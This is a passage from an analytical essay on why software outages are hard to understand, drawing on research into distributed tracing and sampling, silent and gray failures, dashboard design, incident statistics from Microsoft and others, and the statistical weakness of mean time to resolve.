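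Majors, Fong-Jones and Miranda's view that the hard part of debugging is finding the faulty code doesn't fit such cases. A trace would show that payment stopped waiting for the fraud service and charged the card. To recognise this as a problem, someone has to know both teams' rules and see how they interact. Hochstein calls this a problem of synthesis, which a company organised around analysis has not prepared anyone to solve. The responders have to work out how the whole system is behaving by combining what each of them knows, while the outage continues.

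He doubts that AI tools will help, reasoning that if the best people struggle with such incidents, AI will too. That doesn't follow, because he attributes the difficulty to no one person knowing how all the parts work, and software that can read every team's code and documents may not have that limitation.

### Whether the account can be tested

Perrow's theory is the oldest part of the account, and critics have questioned whether any evidence could refute it. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that it does not appear to be falsifiable, because a long record without a normal accident never rules out a future one, and because whether an accident counts as normal depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. They still think engineers should learn the theory because, even if it is a truism, society does not act as though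 it were true.

Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory's concepts are vague and that it applies to very few accidents. Perrow accepts the second point. He writes that accidents from the failure of a single component are vastly more frequent, and he does not count Chernobyl, Bhopal or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as normal accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in each. He did make a numerical forecast in 1981, of about 16 more serious accidents or near accidents at US nuclear plants within five years, but people could disagree widely about what counts as a near accident.

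Cook's claim has a similar weakness, because an investigator who expects several causes can always find another by looking further. Perrow points out that after an accident, investigators blame conditions A and B, but nobody inspects the plants that had A and B and no accident. A software company could make this comparison by listing the faults present on ordinary days as well as on days with outages. If most of its outages required only one fault, Cook would be wrong about that company.

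Other parts of the account are easier to test. Bainbridge's claim about attention is already based on experiments. Researchers could test Woods' theorem by asking engineers to predict what a change will do in systems of different sizes, then making the change and scoring the predictions.

Resilience engineers argue that complex systems work only because of people. This is their reply to the objection that engineers seem to understand their systems well enough, since they resolve most incidents. Cook writes that operators continuously create safety by adjusting to changing conditions, and usually stop developing failures before they become accidents. SNAFUcatchers claims that without constant human effort many internet platforms would stop working within days, most within weeks, and all within a year, but gives no measurements to support these figures.

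This answer is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to refute, because the account now attributes failures to complexity and recoveries to human skill. A better reply is that engineers can resolve an incident without understanding it. The shop's engineers, for example, could have undone the release without learning about the dead server. Hochstein's argument also predicts that incidents that cross team boundaries should take longer to resolve than equally severe ones inside a single service, which could turn out to be false.

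### Do outages have root causes?

Allspaw brought Cook's argument about causes to a wide audience of software engineers in Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (2012). He wrote that complex systems have no root cause of failure, and that anyone who has found only one has not investigated far enough. In Surfing Complexity's *Root cause of failure, root cause of success* (2021), Hochstein compares a successful project to a team pushing a boulder up a hill that no member could move alone. Asking which member was the root cause of the team's success would make no sense.

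Many engineers find this hard to accept, because outages often follow directly from one change. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare's latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* attributes some of the biggest outages of recent years to single changes that each went out to a whole network of machines. If undoing such a change restores the service, the change can seem to be the root cause.

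In the example of the overloaded database, either undoing the release or adding a server would have ended the outage. A successful rollback proves that the outage wouldn't have happened without the release, but not that the release alone was enough to cause it. If the team only rolls back the release, the shop still has a single database server, and the next increase in load may bring it down. Allspaw worries that a team that thinks it has found the single cause will believe the problem can't come back.

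A reader of Allspaw's 2012 post objected that the crash of Air France flight 447 did have a root cause, which was that the pilots held the nose up during a stall. With enough altitude, a pilot can recover from a stall by pushing the nose down. Allspaw replied that the pilots must have had a reason, and that preventing similar accidents depends on finding out why their actions made sense to them. Another reader complained that such advice was abstract, and said that the problems at companies where he had worked were often more basic, such as a metric that nobody was watching.

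Denying root causes altogether goes too far. Suppose the new release had made 400 queries per checkout instead of 40. At 100 checkouts per second, that is 40,000 queries per second, four times what both database servers can handle together. The shop would have failed on an ordinary day, with no sale and both servers running. It would then be fair to call the release the root cause of the database failure. Allspaw could still usefully ask how the release passed its tests and why it reached every machine at once. But every event has further conditions if one looks back far enough, and investigators can still identify a fire's cause as arson or faulty wiring even though the fire also needed oxygen.

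The November 2025 outage at the internet company Cloudflare shows how much the two sides can agree on in practice. In Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025), Hochstein treats the immediate trigger, a file that had outgrown a fixed size limit, as an example of saturation, the tendency of complex systems to run into their limits. Cloudflare announced in 2026 that it had finished work that would have prevented the outage, including safer ways of making configuration changes. These should also protect against changes unrelated to that file. The same kind of accident can recur, and a company can prepare for it, even if Cook is right that an identical one was already very unlikely.

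People who reject root causes disagree about what to do instead. According to Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design?*, the safety researcher Nancy Leveson is as critical as Cook of blaming root causes and human error. But she holds that engineers should design systems with controls that eliminate or reduce hazards, whereas resilience engineers put more weight on people's ability to adapt. Woods' theorem is a problem for her approach, because designers' models are incomplete too. But designers can take months to correct their models, while the operators at Three Mile Island had only minutes.

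## Studies of deployed telemetry: what gets recorded and what is lost

Engineers rely on telemetry to correct their mental models of a system, but this works only if the telemetry covers the part they are wrong about. Since 2010, companies and university groups have published measurements of how much of a system's activity is recorded. Large services often discard nearly all of their traces to save money. The traces they keep can be incomplete, and some failures leave no log message.

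### How Dapper follows a request

Google built its tracing system, Dapper, because an engineer who saw only that web searches were slow might not know which services those searches had used. Teams added and changed services from week to week, as Sigelman and colleagues explain.

Dapper attaches a small packet of data, the trace context, to the work each machine does for a request. The context includes the identifiers of the trace and the current span. Suppose an order reaches the online shop's gateway, which gives it trace number 7001 and opens span 1. (Dapper's real identifiers are random 64-bit numbers.) When the gateway calls checkout, Dapper opens span 2 for the call, records span 1 as its parent, and sends the numbers 7001 and 2 with the message. Both services log their timings under span 2.

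Within a machine, when a program sets a task aside for another thread to finish, Dapper stores the trace context with the task. Clocks on different machines can disagree, so Dapper's analysis tools use the caller's times to set limits on the service's times, since a service can't receive a request before the caller sends it.

Google's application developers added almost no tracing code themselves. Nearly all of their programs used the same libraries for threads, deferred tasks and calls between machines, so the Dapper team put the tracing code in those libraries. It took fewer than 1,000 lines of C++ and fewer than 800 of Java. Sigelman and colleagues thought a tracing system that depended on every team's cooperation would keep breaking, because somebody would always forget a step or get it wrong.

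Of thousands of applications, 73 still needed some manual help to pass the trace context along. Dapper could not trace a few other programs because they communicated through libraries without tracing code. The team could only estimate Dapper's coverage, because a program that produces no trace data does not appear in Dapper.

Shared libraries can record that one service called another and how long the call took, but not the purpose of the call. To protect privacy, Dapper also did not record message contents. Developers could add their own notes, such as whether a lookup had found its answer in a cache, and 70% of spans had at least one.

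Sigelman and colleagues report that even Google's best engineers routinely guessed wrong about why searches were slow, and that they could answer many such questions conclusively with traces from Dapper, the company's in-house system. A team rebuilding Google's ad review service estimated that Dapper's data had helped it cut response times a hundredfold.

"Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure" acknowledges that the tool was better at showing which part of a system was slow than at showing why. For example, a request may be slow only because others were ahead of it in a queue. If a program saves up several requests and writes them to disk together, Dapper attributes the whole write to one of them. During an outage of a shared storage system, engineers needed totals across all its users within about ten minutes, which was faster than Dapper could produce them.

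### The odds of catching a rare failure

Tracing slows a service down, so Dapper recorded only a sample of requests. Sigelman and colleagues measured the delay on a web search cluster at several sampling rates. The table lists their measurements alongside the odds of catching a fault, assuming Dapper samples each request independently.

| Requests traced | Added delay in web search | Chance of tracing at least one of 100 faulty requests | Faulty requests needed for even odds |
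|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.3% | 100% | 1 |
| 1 in 16 | 2.1% | 99.8% | 11 |
| 1 in 1,024 | None measurable | 9.3% | 710 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Not reported | 1.0% | 6,932 |

Dapper's first production version used an average rate of 1 in 1,024 throughout Google. At that rate, the chance of missing any one request is 1,023/1,024. The chance of catching at least one of 100 faulty requests is therefore:

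`1 − (1 − 1/1024)^100 ≈ 0.093`

If 40 of the shop's checkouts are slow every minute, the fault has to last almost 18 minutes before there is an even chance of having at least one trace of a slow checkout. That trace could show where the delay is. An engineer might want ten traces to notice that the slow orders all come from customers with long order histories, and collecting those would take more than four hours on average.

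Storage limited Google's sampling rate more than delay did. At 1 in 16, the effect of tracing on web search was already within the experiment's margin of error, but that rate would have produced 64 times as many traces as 1 in 1,024. Google's clusters were producing more than a terabyte of sampled traces a day, and engineers wanted to keep them for at least two weeks. Google also added a second round of sampling at collection, which discarded whole traces according to their identifiers. If that round keeps half of the traces, the number of faulty requests needed for even odds of keeping a trace of at least one doubles to about 1,420.

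Sigelman and colleagues argue that low sampling rates rarely matter on a busy service, because a notable pattern that appears once will appear thousands of times. This is right for faults that persist. A service that handles 50,000 requests per second gets 4.3 billion a day, so a fault that affects one request in a million will affect about 4,300 of them. If about one request in 1,000 is traced, the fault will appear in about four traces. But a fault that affects 100 customers one afternoon and never returns will probably not appear in any trace.

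Services with less traffic can avoid these odds by tracing every request. Sigelman and colleagues say this is practical at dozens of requests per second, and the shop handles 17 checkouts per second. Google was also introducing adaptive sampling, which targets a fixed number of traces per second and so automatically samples a larger share of requests when traffic is low.

Low sampling rates persisted after Dapper's early years. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefit of Hindsight*, report that Jaeger, a popular open-source tracing tool, samples 0.1% of requests by default and that some companies sample as few as 0.001%. At the lower rate, if a fault affects 100 requests, the chance that any of them is traced is about one in a thousand.

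### Choosing traces after the fact

Dapper uses head sampling, which means it chooses which requests to trace when they arrive, before anyone can know which will go wrong. Tail sampling instead traces every request and sends all the spans to a collector, which decides whether to keep each trace once the request is over. The collector might keep the trace of every request that failed or took longer than two seconds, which would include all of the shop's slow orders.

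Tail sampling reduces storage costs, but every service still has to produce spans for every request and send them over the network. Zhang and colleagues calculate that tail sampling needs 100 times the collector capacity of head sampling at 1%.

The tracing system Hindsight uses retroactive sampling, which works like a car's dashboard camera that saves the last hour of footage when it detects a jolt. Hindsight records every request but leaves the data in the memory of the machines that handled it. Each machine also keeps a pointer to the machine the request came from. If an order takes too long, for example, the payment service fires a trigger, and Hindsight follows the pointers from machine to machine to collect the full trace. If nothing fires a trigger, newer data overwrites the old.

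The researchers tested all of these methods on 93 services modelled on those of the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1% of requests marked as the ones worth catching. The final version of *The Benefit of Hindsight* (2023) gives these results:

| Method | Marked requests with a complete trace | Loss of peak throughput | Highest network use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | About 1% | Almost none | 1.4 MB/s |
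| Tail sampling | About 100% at 1,000 requests per second, 28% at 3,000 | 14% | 78 MB/s |
| Hindsight | 99–100% at every load | Under 3.5% | 2.6 MB/s |

Tail sampling did badly under load because the collector fell behind and the services dropped spans, which left most traces incomplete. At peak load it caught fewer of the marked requests than head sampling did. Making the services wait for the collector saved more traces but reduced peak throughput by 42%.

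This test favoured Hindsight, because the researchers had it fire a trigger directly for each marked request. If a trigger comes late, the data may already be gone. With the default gigabyte of memory, Hindsight can keep about a minute of data. With a tenth of that memory, it still saved more than 90% of traces when triggers came three seconds late, but fewer than 20% when they came 6.4 seconds late. A customer's complaint the next morning would come too late to serve as a trigger. The trigger also has to be a symptom that software can recognise, such as an error or a long wait.

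Hindsight helps engineers explain delays that requests cause one another, which they could not do with Dapper's separate traces. A trigger can save the traces of other requests that recently passed through the same queue. In a test on a distributed file system, the researchers sent ten slow requests that held up the others. The delayed requests fired the trigger, and the saved traces included those of all ten slow requests.

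### Missing pieces at Meta and Alibaba

Even when a company chooses to trace a request, it may record only part of the request's path. *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) studied 6.5 million traces from one day in December 2022, when Meta ran 18,500 services. The traces covered advertisement management, notifications, and the ranking of items such as posts in a feed.

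Meta's sampling rules apply to individual services, so a trace can start partway through a request or stop before the end. A trace also stops at any service that has no tracing code or has reached its limit for trace data. The calling service's records may then show that it sent a message, but not what happened as a result. In ranking requests, 80% of the call paths that reached the third level broke off there in this way.

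Most ranking traces were unaffected because they averaged only 2.3 levels deep. Some of the breaks in the other traces were at databases, which usually make no further calls, so little was missing there. But in most cases Huye and colleagues could not tell from the traces which service was missing or what it did next. The losses were worst on the longest paths, which are also the hardest for an engineer to reconstruct without a trace.

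Some of Meta's traces are too big for anyone to read. A typical notifications trace contained 498 service executions, and the largest advertisement trace contained more than 250,000. Engineers need tools that summarise many traces, and these tools usually assume that similar requests behave alike.

Huye and colleagues found that where a request entered Meta's system predicted little about the rest of its trace. Predicting one step at a time worked better. Between 72% and 82% of the operations that called other services called the same set of operations more than half the time. The number of calls and whether they ran at the same time or one after another were harder to predict. Meta's traces can therefore help an engineer guess what a service will do next, but not what a whole request will do.

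Some of Alibaba's traces contained records that contradicted one another about the structure of a request. Huye, Liu and Sambasivan of Tufts University reported in 2024 that discarding these traces would leave only 58% of Alibaba's 2021 dataset and 86% of its 2022 dataset. Their repair tool, Casper, raised these figures to 84% and 99%.

### Failures that leave no error message

Traces mostly record calls between services, so when something goes wrong inside a program, engineers often have only its log. In *Be Conservative*, Yuan, Park and colleagues (2012) examined 250 randomly chosen failure reports from five widely used software systems. In more than half, the existing log messages were not enough to diagnose the failure well.

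Most of the unlogged failures had still produced a generic sign of trouble, such as an error code returned to the program by the operating system, but programmers had not written code to log it. These gaps are easy to fix automatically. Yuan and colleagues built a tool, Errlog, that finds them in the source code and adds log messages. The added messages slowed programs by 1.4% and, in a controlled user study, cut the time taken to diagnose failures by 60.7%.

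Errlog can't help when the program never encounters an error. A bug in a distributed system can break a guarantee that other programs rely on, even though every operation appears to succeed. *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Lou, 2022) examines 109 of these silent failures in nine widely used systems. Most of the broken guarantees dated back to the system's first stable release, so new features were not the main cause.

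*Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures in Production Distributed Systems* (Lou, Parikesit and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ZooKeeper, a program that services use to share information such as their addresses. A service can register its address as a temporary entry, which ZooKeeper is supposed to delete when the service disconnects. If a bug leaves the entry in place, other programs keep getting the address of a server that is gone. ZooKeeper logs no error. A trace of the lookup would show a quick, successful reply, and the first visible errors might come from programs trying to reach the dead server.

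Developers usually write tests of a system's guarantees before they release it. Lou and colleagues developed a method that turns these tests into checkers that run in production. In four distributed systems, the checkers detected 15 of the 20 real silent failures that the researchers reproduced, with little effect on speed. However, the checkers cover only guarantees that a developer thought to test.

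### Gray failure

In other cases, users notice a failure that the monitoring doesn't detect. Many services answer a regular health check, a simple request meant to confirm that the program is running. Suppose the shop's fraud service answers its health check in a millisecond because the check doesn't involve the database, but every real request for a fraud score needs the database and times out. The monitoring software reports that the service is healthy, and the shop keeps sending it orders.

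Ryan Huang, then at Johns Hopkins University, and his colleagues described gray failure in a 2017 paper. Huang argues that existing protections usually assume a component either works or stops, but many faults in large systems don't fit that description. He considers the key feature of gray failure to be "differential observability", meaning some parts of a system have evidence of the fault and others don't.

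In the example, the payment service's requests to the fraud service keep timing out. Huang's remedy, a system called Panorama, automatically analyses source code to turn any component into an observer of the others. It would have the payment service report its timeouts to the monitoring software as evidence of a problem in the fraud service. This requires no new sensor, because the information is already in the system.

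Hardware can fail in a similar way. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) gathered 101 reports of equipment that kept running but far below its normal speed, including processors that ran at half speed for lack of power. The reports came from engineers who still remembered the incidents, some of which dated back to 2000. The reports are good evidence that such failures happen, but not of how common they are.

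### Dashboards and the questions behind them

*Pivot Tracing* (Mace, Roelke and Fonseca, 2020) points out that each machine or component keeps its own logs and metrics, which makes it very hard to connect events across them. Beyond the decisions about what to record, whoever builds a dashboard also chooses which numbers to show and how to group them.

Suppose the shop's dashboard shows the share of failed orders at each of its four data centres, normally 0.5%. Then one payment method, which accounts for 0.2% of orders, stops working completely. All four lines rise to about 0.7%, which looks like ordinary variation. A chart of the same data grouped by payment method would show one line jumping to 100%.

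Adding a chart for every possible question would not solve this, since nobody can watch thousands of charts. Designers of industrial control rooms met the same difficulty decades ago. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that a display suited to normal conditions can disguise the start of abnormal ones. Around 1990, Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed ecological interface design to help operators deal with events that no designer anticipated. They recommended that displays show the relationships that must hold in a working plant as well as the individual readings. For example, the water entering a tank must equal the water leaving it plus the rise in its level. If the figures don't balance, the operator can see that water is escaping, even if no designer anticipated that leak.

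The shop could have a similar chart. In any minute, the number of orders placed should equal the number confirmed, plus the number declined, plus any increase in the number waiting. If customers place 1,000 orders, the shop confirms 955 and declines 12, and the number waiting grows by three, then 30 orders are missing. The chart would reveal any fault that loses orders, even one that logs no error, but it would not show where the orders went.

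The weakness of this approach for software is that people, rather than laws of physics, decide what must balance. If the shop starts letting customers split an order into two deliveries, the figures may stop adding up even though nothing is wrong. Someone who understands how orders work then has to notice this and correct the chart.

### The case for wide event records

Majors and her co-authors instead blame the limits of dashboards on metrics that aggregate data too early, so they want each service to write one record per request, with hundreds of fields.

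The best argument for storing a record of each order is that it lets engineers combine fields. Suppose one chart shows that 20 of the shop's 40 slow orders came from France, and another shows that 20 of the 40 came from the new version of its app. These may be the same 20 orders or entirely different ones, and the charts don't show which. The shop could count orders for each combination of country and app version, but with 200 machines, 30 software releases, 50 countries, ten payment methods and four versions of the app, there are 12 million possible combinations. The shop handles only 1,000 orders a minute, so storing a record of each one takes less space than keeping a count for every combination. Another field would add one entry to each record instead of multiplying the number of counts.

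This can still work with sampling if each wide record is stored with its sampling probability. Dapper stored this probability with each trace so that tools could estimate the true totals. The shop could keep all 40 slow orders from a given minute and 1 in 20 of the 960 ordinary ones. It would store 88 records instead of 1,000, and could still estimate the number of each kind by counting each ordinary record as 20 orders. It would have to decide what to keep after each order finished, as tail sampling and Hindsight do.

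Majors's side can also reply that Dapper's weaknesses shouldn't count against newer tools. Honeycomb's *Ask Miss O11y* (2022) explains that Google, Twitter and Uber built their early tracing systems to supplement their existing monitoring at very large scale. The experience of Google's ad review team supports this reply. Its engineers had added plenty of detail to their traces but couldn't search it interactively, so they had to write a batch program or open traces one at a time. Dapper offered only one index, by service, machine and time, because an index took almost three-quarters as much space as the traces themselves. A tool that let the team query any field within seconds would have been a real advance.

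Wide records therefore prevent the loss caused by adding numbers up too early. They also help with gray failure if the payment service records its timeouts and an engineer can group them by the service it was calling. But they can't restore what no code recorded. In the ZooKeeper example, the record of each lookup could have hundreds of accurate fields and still describe a success, because the fault is that the entry it finds should no longer exist.

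Pivot Tracing partly avoids this problem by letting engineers add measurements to a running system, which helps when a failure recurs. For failures that happen only once, tools that add records before anyone has a particular question are more promising. Errlog does this for ignored errors, and Lou and colleagues do it for violated guarantees.

Vendors have a good argument that wide records let engineers ask more questions, but this is not evidence that engineers understand more failures. Yuan and colleagues measured an improvement in diagnosis from adding error messages to ordinary logs.

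## Statistics from large collections of incidents

Counting incidents can partly show how often engineers detect, locate and explain real failures. Large companies keep a record of every incident, and researchers have classified hundreds of these records by how the problem was discovered, what caused it and what ended it. Much of this research comes from Microsoft, whose staff can study the company's internal database. The research has much more information about detection than about explanation, because researchers tend to choose incidents that somebody has already explained.

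### Outages without a published cause

For *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016), Gunawi, Hao and colleagues searched the web for reports of outages at 32 popular services, including Gmail, Netflix and Amazon's cloud, in every month from 2009 to 2015. They found 1,247 news stories and public postmortems, which described 597 unplanned outages. They found no stated root cause for 355 of these outages (59%).

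This figure measures what companies and reporters published, and a company may have understood an outage without explaining it publicly. Gunawi and colleagues also avoided guessing at causes. If a report blamed "a configuration problem", they recorded a configuration problem but not a software bug or a human error, though either could have produced it. Their sample over-represents companies that publicise their failures. One social network had 23 outages a year in the sample, mostly because it announced them in its own press releases.

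The Microsoft studies don't count the incidents that nobody ever explained, though researchers with access to internal records could. Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, examined severe incidents in a service with hundreds of millions of users. Satarin (2023), who summarises the results in slides with the same title, identifies the service as Microsoft Teams. Ghosh and colleagues excluded about 35% of the incidents because they lacked a complete postmortem, then assigned a cause to each of the remaining 152.

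That is roughly 80 missing incidents. Engineers may never have found the cause of some, and may simply not have finished the paperwork for others. The share without an explanation could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to about a third, or higher if some of the recorded causes are wrong. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation, because every incident studied in depth had to have a detailed root cause analysis.

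### How often monitoring misses a failure

Detection is easier to count, because an incident record usually includes who or what reported the problem. Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Is Better Than Cure*, looked at incidents in 306 Microsoft services during 2022. Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, studied a Microsoft platform that runs language models for customers. The results vary enormously:

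| Study | Incidents counted | Share that monitoring missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ganatra and colleagues | Incidents in 306 services | 3.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Generative AI services | 38.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Other cloud services | 13.7% |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 severe incidents on a language model platform | 26% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, in Satarin's summary | 152 severe incidents in Teams | 36% missed or caught late, 12% unclear |

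The lowest figure is probably the least informative. Monitoring software opens incidents automatically, and Ganatra and colleagues found that some services had monitors that kept raising low-priority incidents which no engineer investigated. Suppose the online shop has 100 real failures in a year, and its monitors catch 60 of them but also open 1,000 incidents when nothing has failed. The monitors will have reported 1,060 of 1,100 incidents, or 96%, despite missing 40% of the real failures.

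Monitoring seems to miss roughly a quarter to a third of severe incidents, or to detect them late. Of the 152 incidents in Teams, 8.6% had no monitor, another 8.6% lacked the necessary telemetry, and 10.5% had a monitor with a bug. The researchers judged that monitoring could not have detected a further 4.6%.

Ganatra and colleagues examined 579 repairs that teams made to their monitoring after incidents. About 40% of the repairs added an alert based on data the service was already recording, while only 18% supplied missing data. These are shares of repairs, not of incidents. The sample included only completed repairs, and recording new data often takes substantial code changes, so the 18% may be an underestimate. Still, teams commonly had the data they needed but hadn't thought to monitor it. Of the new alerts, 45% were for behaviour specific to one service, which a general-purpose tool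 is unlikely to check for.

In 14.5% of the severe incidents at generative AI services that Chen and colleagues classified, the model ran without error and returned a result, but the result was bad or a content filter had malfunctioned. Users were often the first to notice. The services were new, and nearly half were still in development or preview. Of the incidents their monitors reported, 11% were false alarms, compared with 3.8% elsewhere.

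Even a correct alert may not prevent an outage. Ganatra and colleagues describe many outages in which a monitor had already reported a milder problem, but the engineer on call didn't act because no document explained why the alert had fired.

### Why severe incidents last so long

For each Teams incident, Ghosh and colleagues also looked for whatever had delayed mitigation, the point at which customers stop suffering. Satarin gives these shares:

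| Source of delay | Share of 152 incidents |
|---|---|
| None | 27.6% |
| Unclear | 27.6% |
| Poor documentation or procedures | 10.5% |
| Slow deployment of the fix | 10.5% |
| Manual work | 9.2% |
| Complex root cause | 7.2% |
| Dependence on another party | 7.2% |

A complex root cause was the recorded reason for delay in only about 11 incidents. In 30%, poor documentation, manual steps or slow deployment caused the delay after engineers had identified the problem. These figures are evidence against the view that incidents last mainly because engineers can't work out what is wrong.

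I would not take the 7.2% at face value, though, because the researchers could not tell what caused the delay in more than a quarter of the cases, and the incidents they excluded for incomplete postmortems may have been harder to explain. Engineers can also end an incident before they understand it. Code and configuration bugs caused about 40% of the Teams incidents, but in nearly 80% of all the incidents engineers restored service without fixing code or configuration. They undid a recent change, added capacity, or waited for another team or company to repair something. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in AI services, where code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents and code fixes ended 7.6%. Mitigation times are therefore a poor measure of how long engineers take to explain an incident.

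There is less quantitative evidence on why diagnosis itself is slow. *Failures and Fixes* (2020) identifies two difficulties for investigators: the architecture is complex, and diagnostic information is scattered across support systems. Chen and colleagues add that one symptom can have several possible causes. If a model starts producing gibberish, the cause might be a faulty processor, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse of the service.

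Finding the right team can also take time. Engineers reassigned about 14% of the AI incidents reported by people and about 9% of those raised by monitors. An alert usually names the service that triggered it, whereas a customer can describe only what went wrong on the screen.

### What people still did on a language model platform

The platform that Ranganathan and colleagues studied detected incidents well by these standards. Between April and June 2025 it had 156 severe incidents, and monitoring caught 115 of them, or 74%, before a customer complained. People did most of the work after detection. They ended 44 incidents with an urgent change to code or configuration and 15 by adding capacity. Restarts ended another 14 and rerouting traffic ended seven, both with partial automation. In one case, engineers deleted a faulty deployment.

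The remaining 75 incidents, or 48%, needed no technical change. The problem was temporary or the system repaired itself, but a person still had to decide that it was safe to do nothing. Monitoring had detected 61 of these incidents.

Operators who leave a system alone are predicting that it will recover, which takes a higher grade of understanding than detection. Ranganathan and colleagues want AI agents to take over this decision. This could save considerable time, but automated recovery went badly in some of the outages that Gunawi and colleagues collected. In one, software responded to a configuration error by making clients send a flood of queries. The queries overwhelmed a database, which led the clients to send more.

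Half the severe incidents on the language model platform were over within six to eight hours, depending on the month. The slower quarter took far longer:

| Month (2025) | Median time to mitigate | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| April | 8 hours | 32 hours |
| May | 7 hours | 49 hours |
| June | 6 hours | 12 hours |

The 75th percentile of mitigation time for May was 49 hours, so about a quarter of that month's incidents took at least that long to mitigate. The paper's summary describes mitigation as taking "up to 49 hours", which makes the figure sound like a maximum.

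*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), an earlier paper on the same 156 incidents, defines a separate measure, time to diagnose, which runs from detection to diagnosis. Neither paper publishes figures for it, so readers cannot tell how much of those 49 hours engineers spent trying to understand the problem and how much they spent testing and releasing a fix.

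The causes reported in these papers also need careful interpretation. The researchers attributed 60% of the incidents to the inference engine, the software that runs the models, and classified 40% of those engine failures as timeouts. A timeout is a symptom that helps locate the failure, but an engineer still has to find out why the engine was slow. When an incident had several contributing factors, Ranganathan and colleagues chose the one that appeared earliest in the written summary, though Cook would object to choosing a single factor at all. Two people applying this rule agreed about 90% of the time, which confirms that the rule is clear but not that the first factor mattered most.

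The engineers did explain some of the timeouts. Long requests were reaching the time limit at the front of the system, even though the servers behind it eventually finished the work. They began sending results in pieces to keep the connection alive, and the share of one affected customer's requests that timed out fell from 2.72% in February to 0.01% in May. These figures cover only one customer and have no comparison group, but a fix that nearly eliminates a fault is better evidence for an explanation than a label in a database.

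### The trouble with mean time to resolve

Companies often summarise their incidents with one number, the mean time to resolve (MTTR), which is the average duration of an incident. Vendors use it to advertise their tools. Courtney Nash, a researcher at the reliability company Verica, tested it on the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), her collection of more than 10,000 public incident reports from about 600 organisations. In her talk *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, she explains that the durations are strongly skewed, with most incidents short and a few extremely long.

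One long incident can dominate the mean. Suppose the online shop has ten incidents in the quarter before it buys a new observability tool and ten in the quarter after:

| Quarter | Durations in minutes | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50, 60, 90, 960 | 130 | 35 |
| After | 12, 18, 24, 30, 36, 48, 60, 72, 92, 108 | 50 | 42 |

The shop's typical incident took longer to resolve in the second quarter than in the first, although the vendor could truthfully claim that the mean time to resolve fell by 62%. The mean fell only because the first quarter had a 16-hour outage and the second did not, which may have been luck. Without that outage, the first quarter's mean would have been 38 minutes.

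More incidents help, but only slowly. In the first quarter, the standard deviation of the durations, a measure of their spread, is about twice the mean. If durations stay that variable and the shop compares two periods with 100 incidents each, the typical chance difference between the two means, as a fraction of the mean, is:

`2 × √(2/100) ≈ 0.28`

If a tool shortened every incident by 10%, the improvement would be indistinguishable from this noise. Reducing the chance difference to 5% would take 3,200 incidents in each period, far more than most companies have.

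Davidovič reached the same conclusion by simulation in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report for Google. Nash ran a similar test on VOID data with an imaginary product that shortened every incident by exactly 10%. For most companies, the change in mean duration varied widely around 10%, and in many runs the mean increased. Only a company with thousands of incidents came close to a reliable result, and Nash says even its mean was sometimes wrong.

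The durations are uncertain too, because someone has to decide when an incident began and ended. Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control*, which analyzes Cloudflare's public data, warns that the time when the company marked an incident as resolved may not be when customers recovered. Different customers may also recover at different times.

VOID's summary of its 2022 findings reports no correlation between an incident's duration and its severity. The Microsoft data suggest one reason. Chen and colleagues found that high-severity AI incidents took longer to mitigate than medium-severity ones, but low-severity incidents took longest because engineers left them until they had time. A team could therefore raise its mean time to resolve by clearing a backlog of low-severity incidents.

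Verica had a commercial interest in this argument. According to its own announcement, it wrote the 2022 report, and the sponsors included Jeli, which sold incident-analysis software. The statistical point holds regardless, and Google's simulation supports it. *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) also reproduces Google's charts of similarly skewed durations at three other companies, the largest of which had 2,186 incidents.

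The median mostly avoids this problem because one extreme incident barely changes it, but it can hide the incidents that matter most. On the language model platform, the median improved slightly from April to May while the 75th percentile rose by half.

### Do better records shorten incidents?

In *8-step framework to cut MTTR for engineering teams* (2025), the incident-management company incident.io promises to cut MTTR by up to 80% in 90 days. Few teams have enough incidents in 90 days for their mean to be informative, and "up to 80%" would be accurate even if only one team had achieved it. Much of the promised reduction comes from assembling people and finding information faster, which is useful but doesn't mean the engineers understand the failure any better.

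Another vendor, Moogsoft, surveyed 1,900 people for its *2022 State of Availability Report* (2022). It concluded that teams were spending too much on too many tools without good results, and that customers often reported incidents before monitoring detected them. Moogsoft had a commercial interest in these conclusions because it was selling an alternative to the tools it criticised. A survey of opinions also can't show whether a tool made diagnosis faster.

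The best evidence in favour of telemetry comes from Ganatra and colleagues. Incidents that customers reported took about 10.7 times as long to detect as those that monitors caught, and 3.75 times as long to mitigate. The researchers excluded the highest and lowest 5% of values before averaging, so a few very long outages don't account for the gap. Mitigation was also especially slow where data and documentation were missing. Telemetry plausibly helped, at least by getting engineers started sooner.

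But the comparison does not isolate the effect of monitoring, because engineers' understanding of a failure may also have led them to monitor it. Teams at Microsoft often add monitors as part of the repairs after an incident, so the failures that monitors catch probably include many that engineers have seen before and already understand. Alerts often link to a troubleshooting guide, and Chen and colleagues found that incidents with a guide ended sooner. A new kind of failure is more likely to have neither a monitor nor a guide, and would probably take longer to fix even with excellent telemetry.

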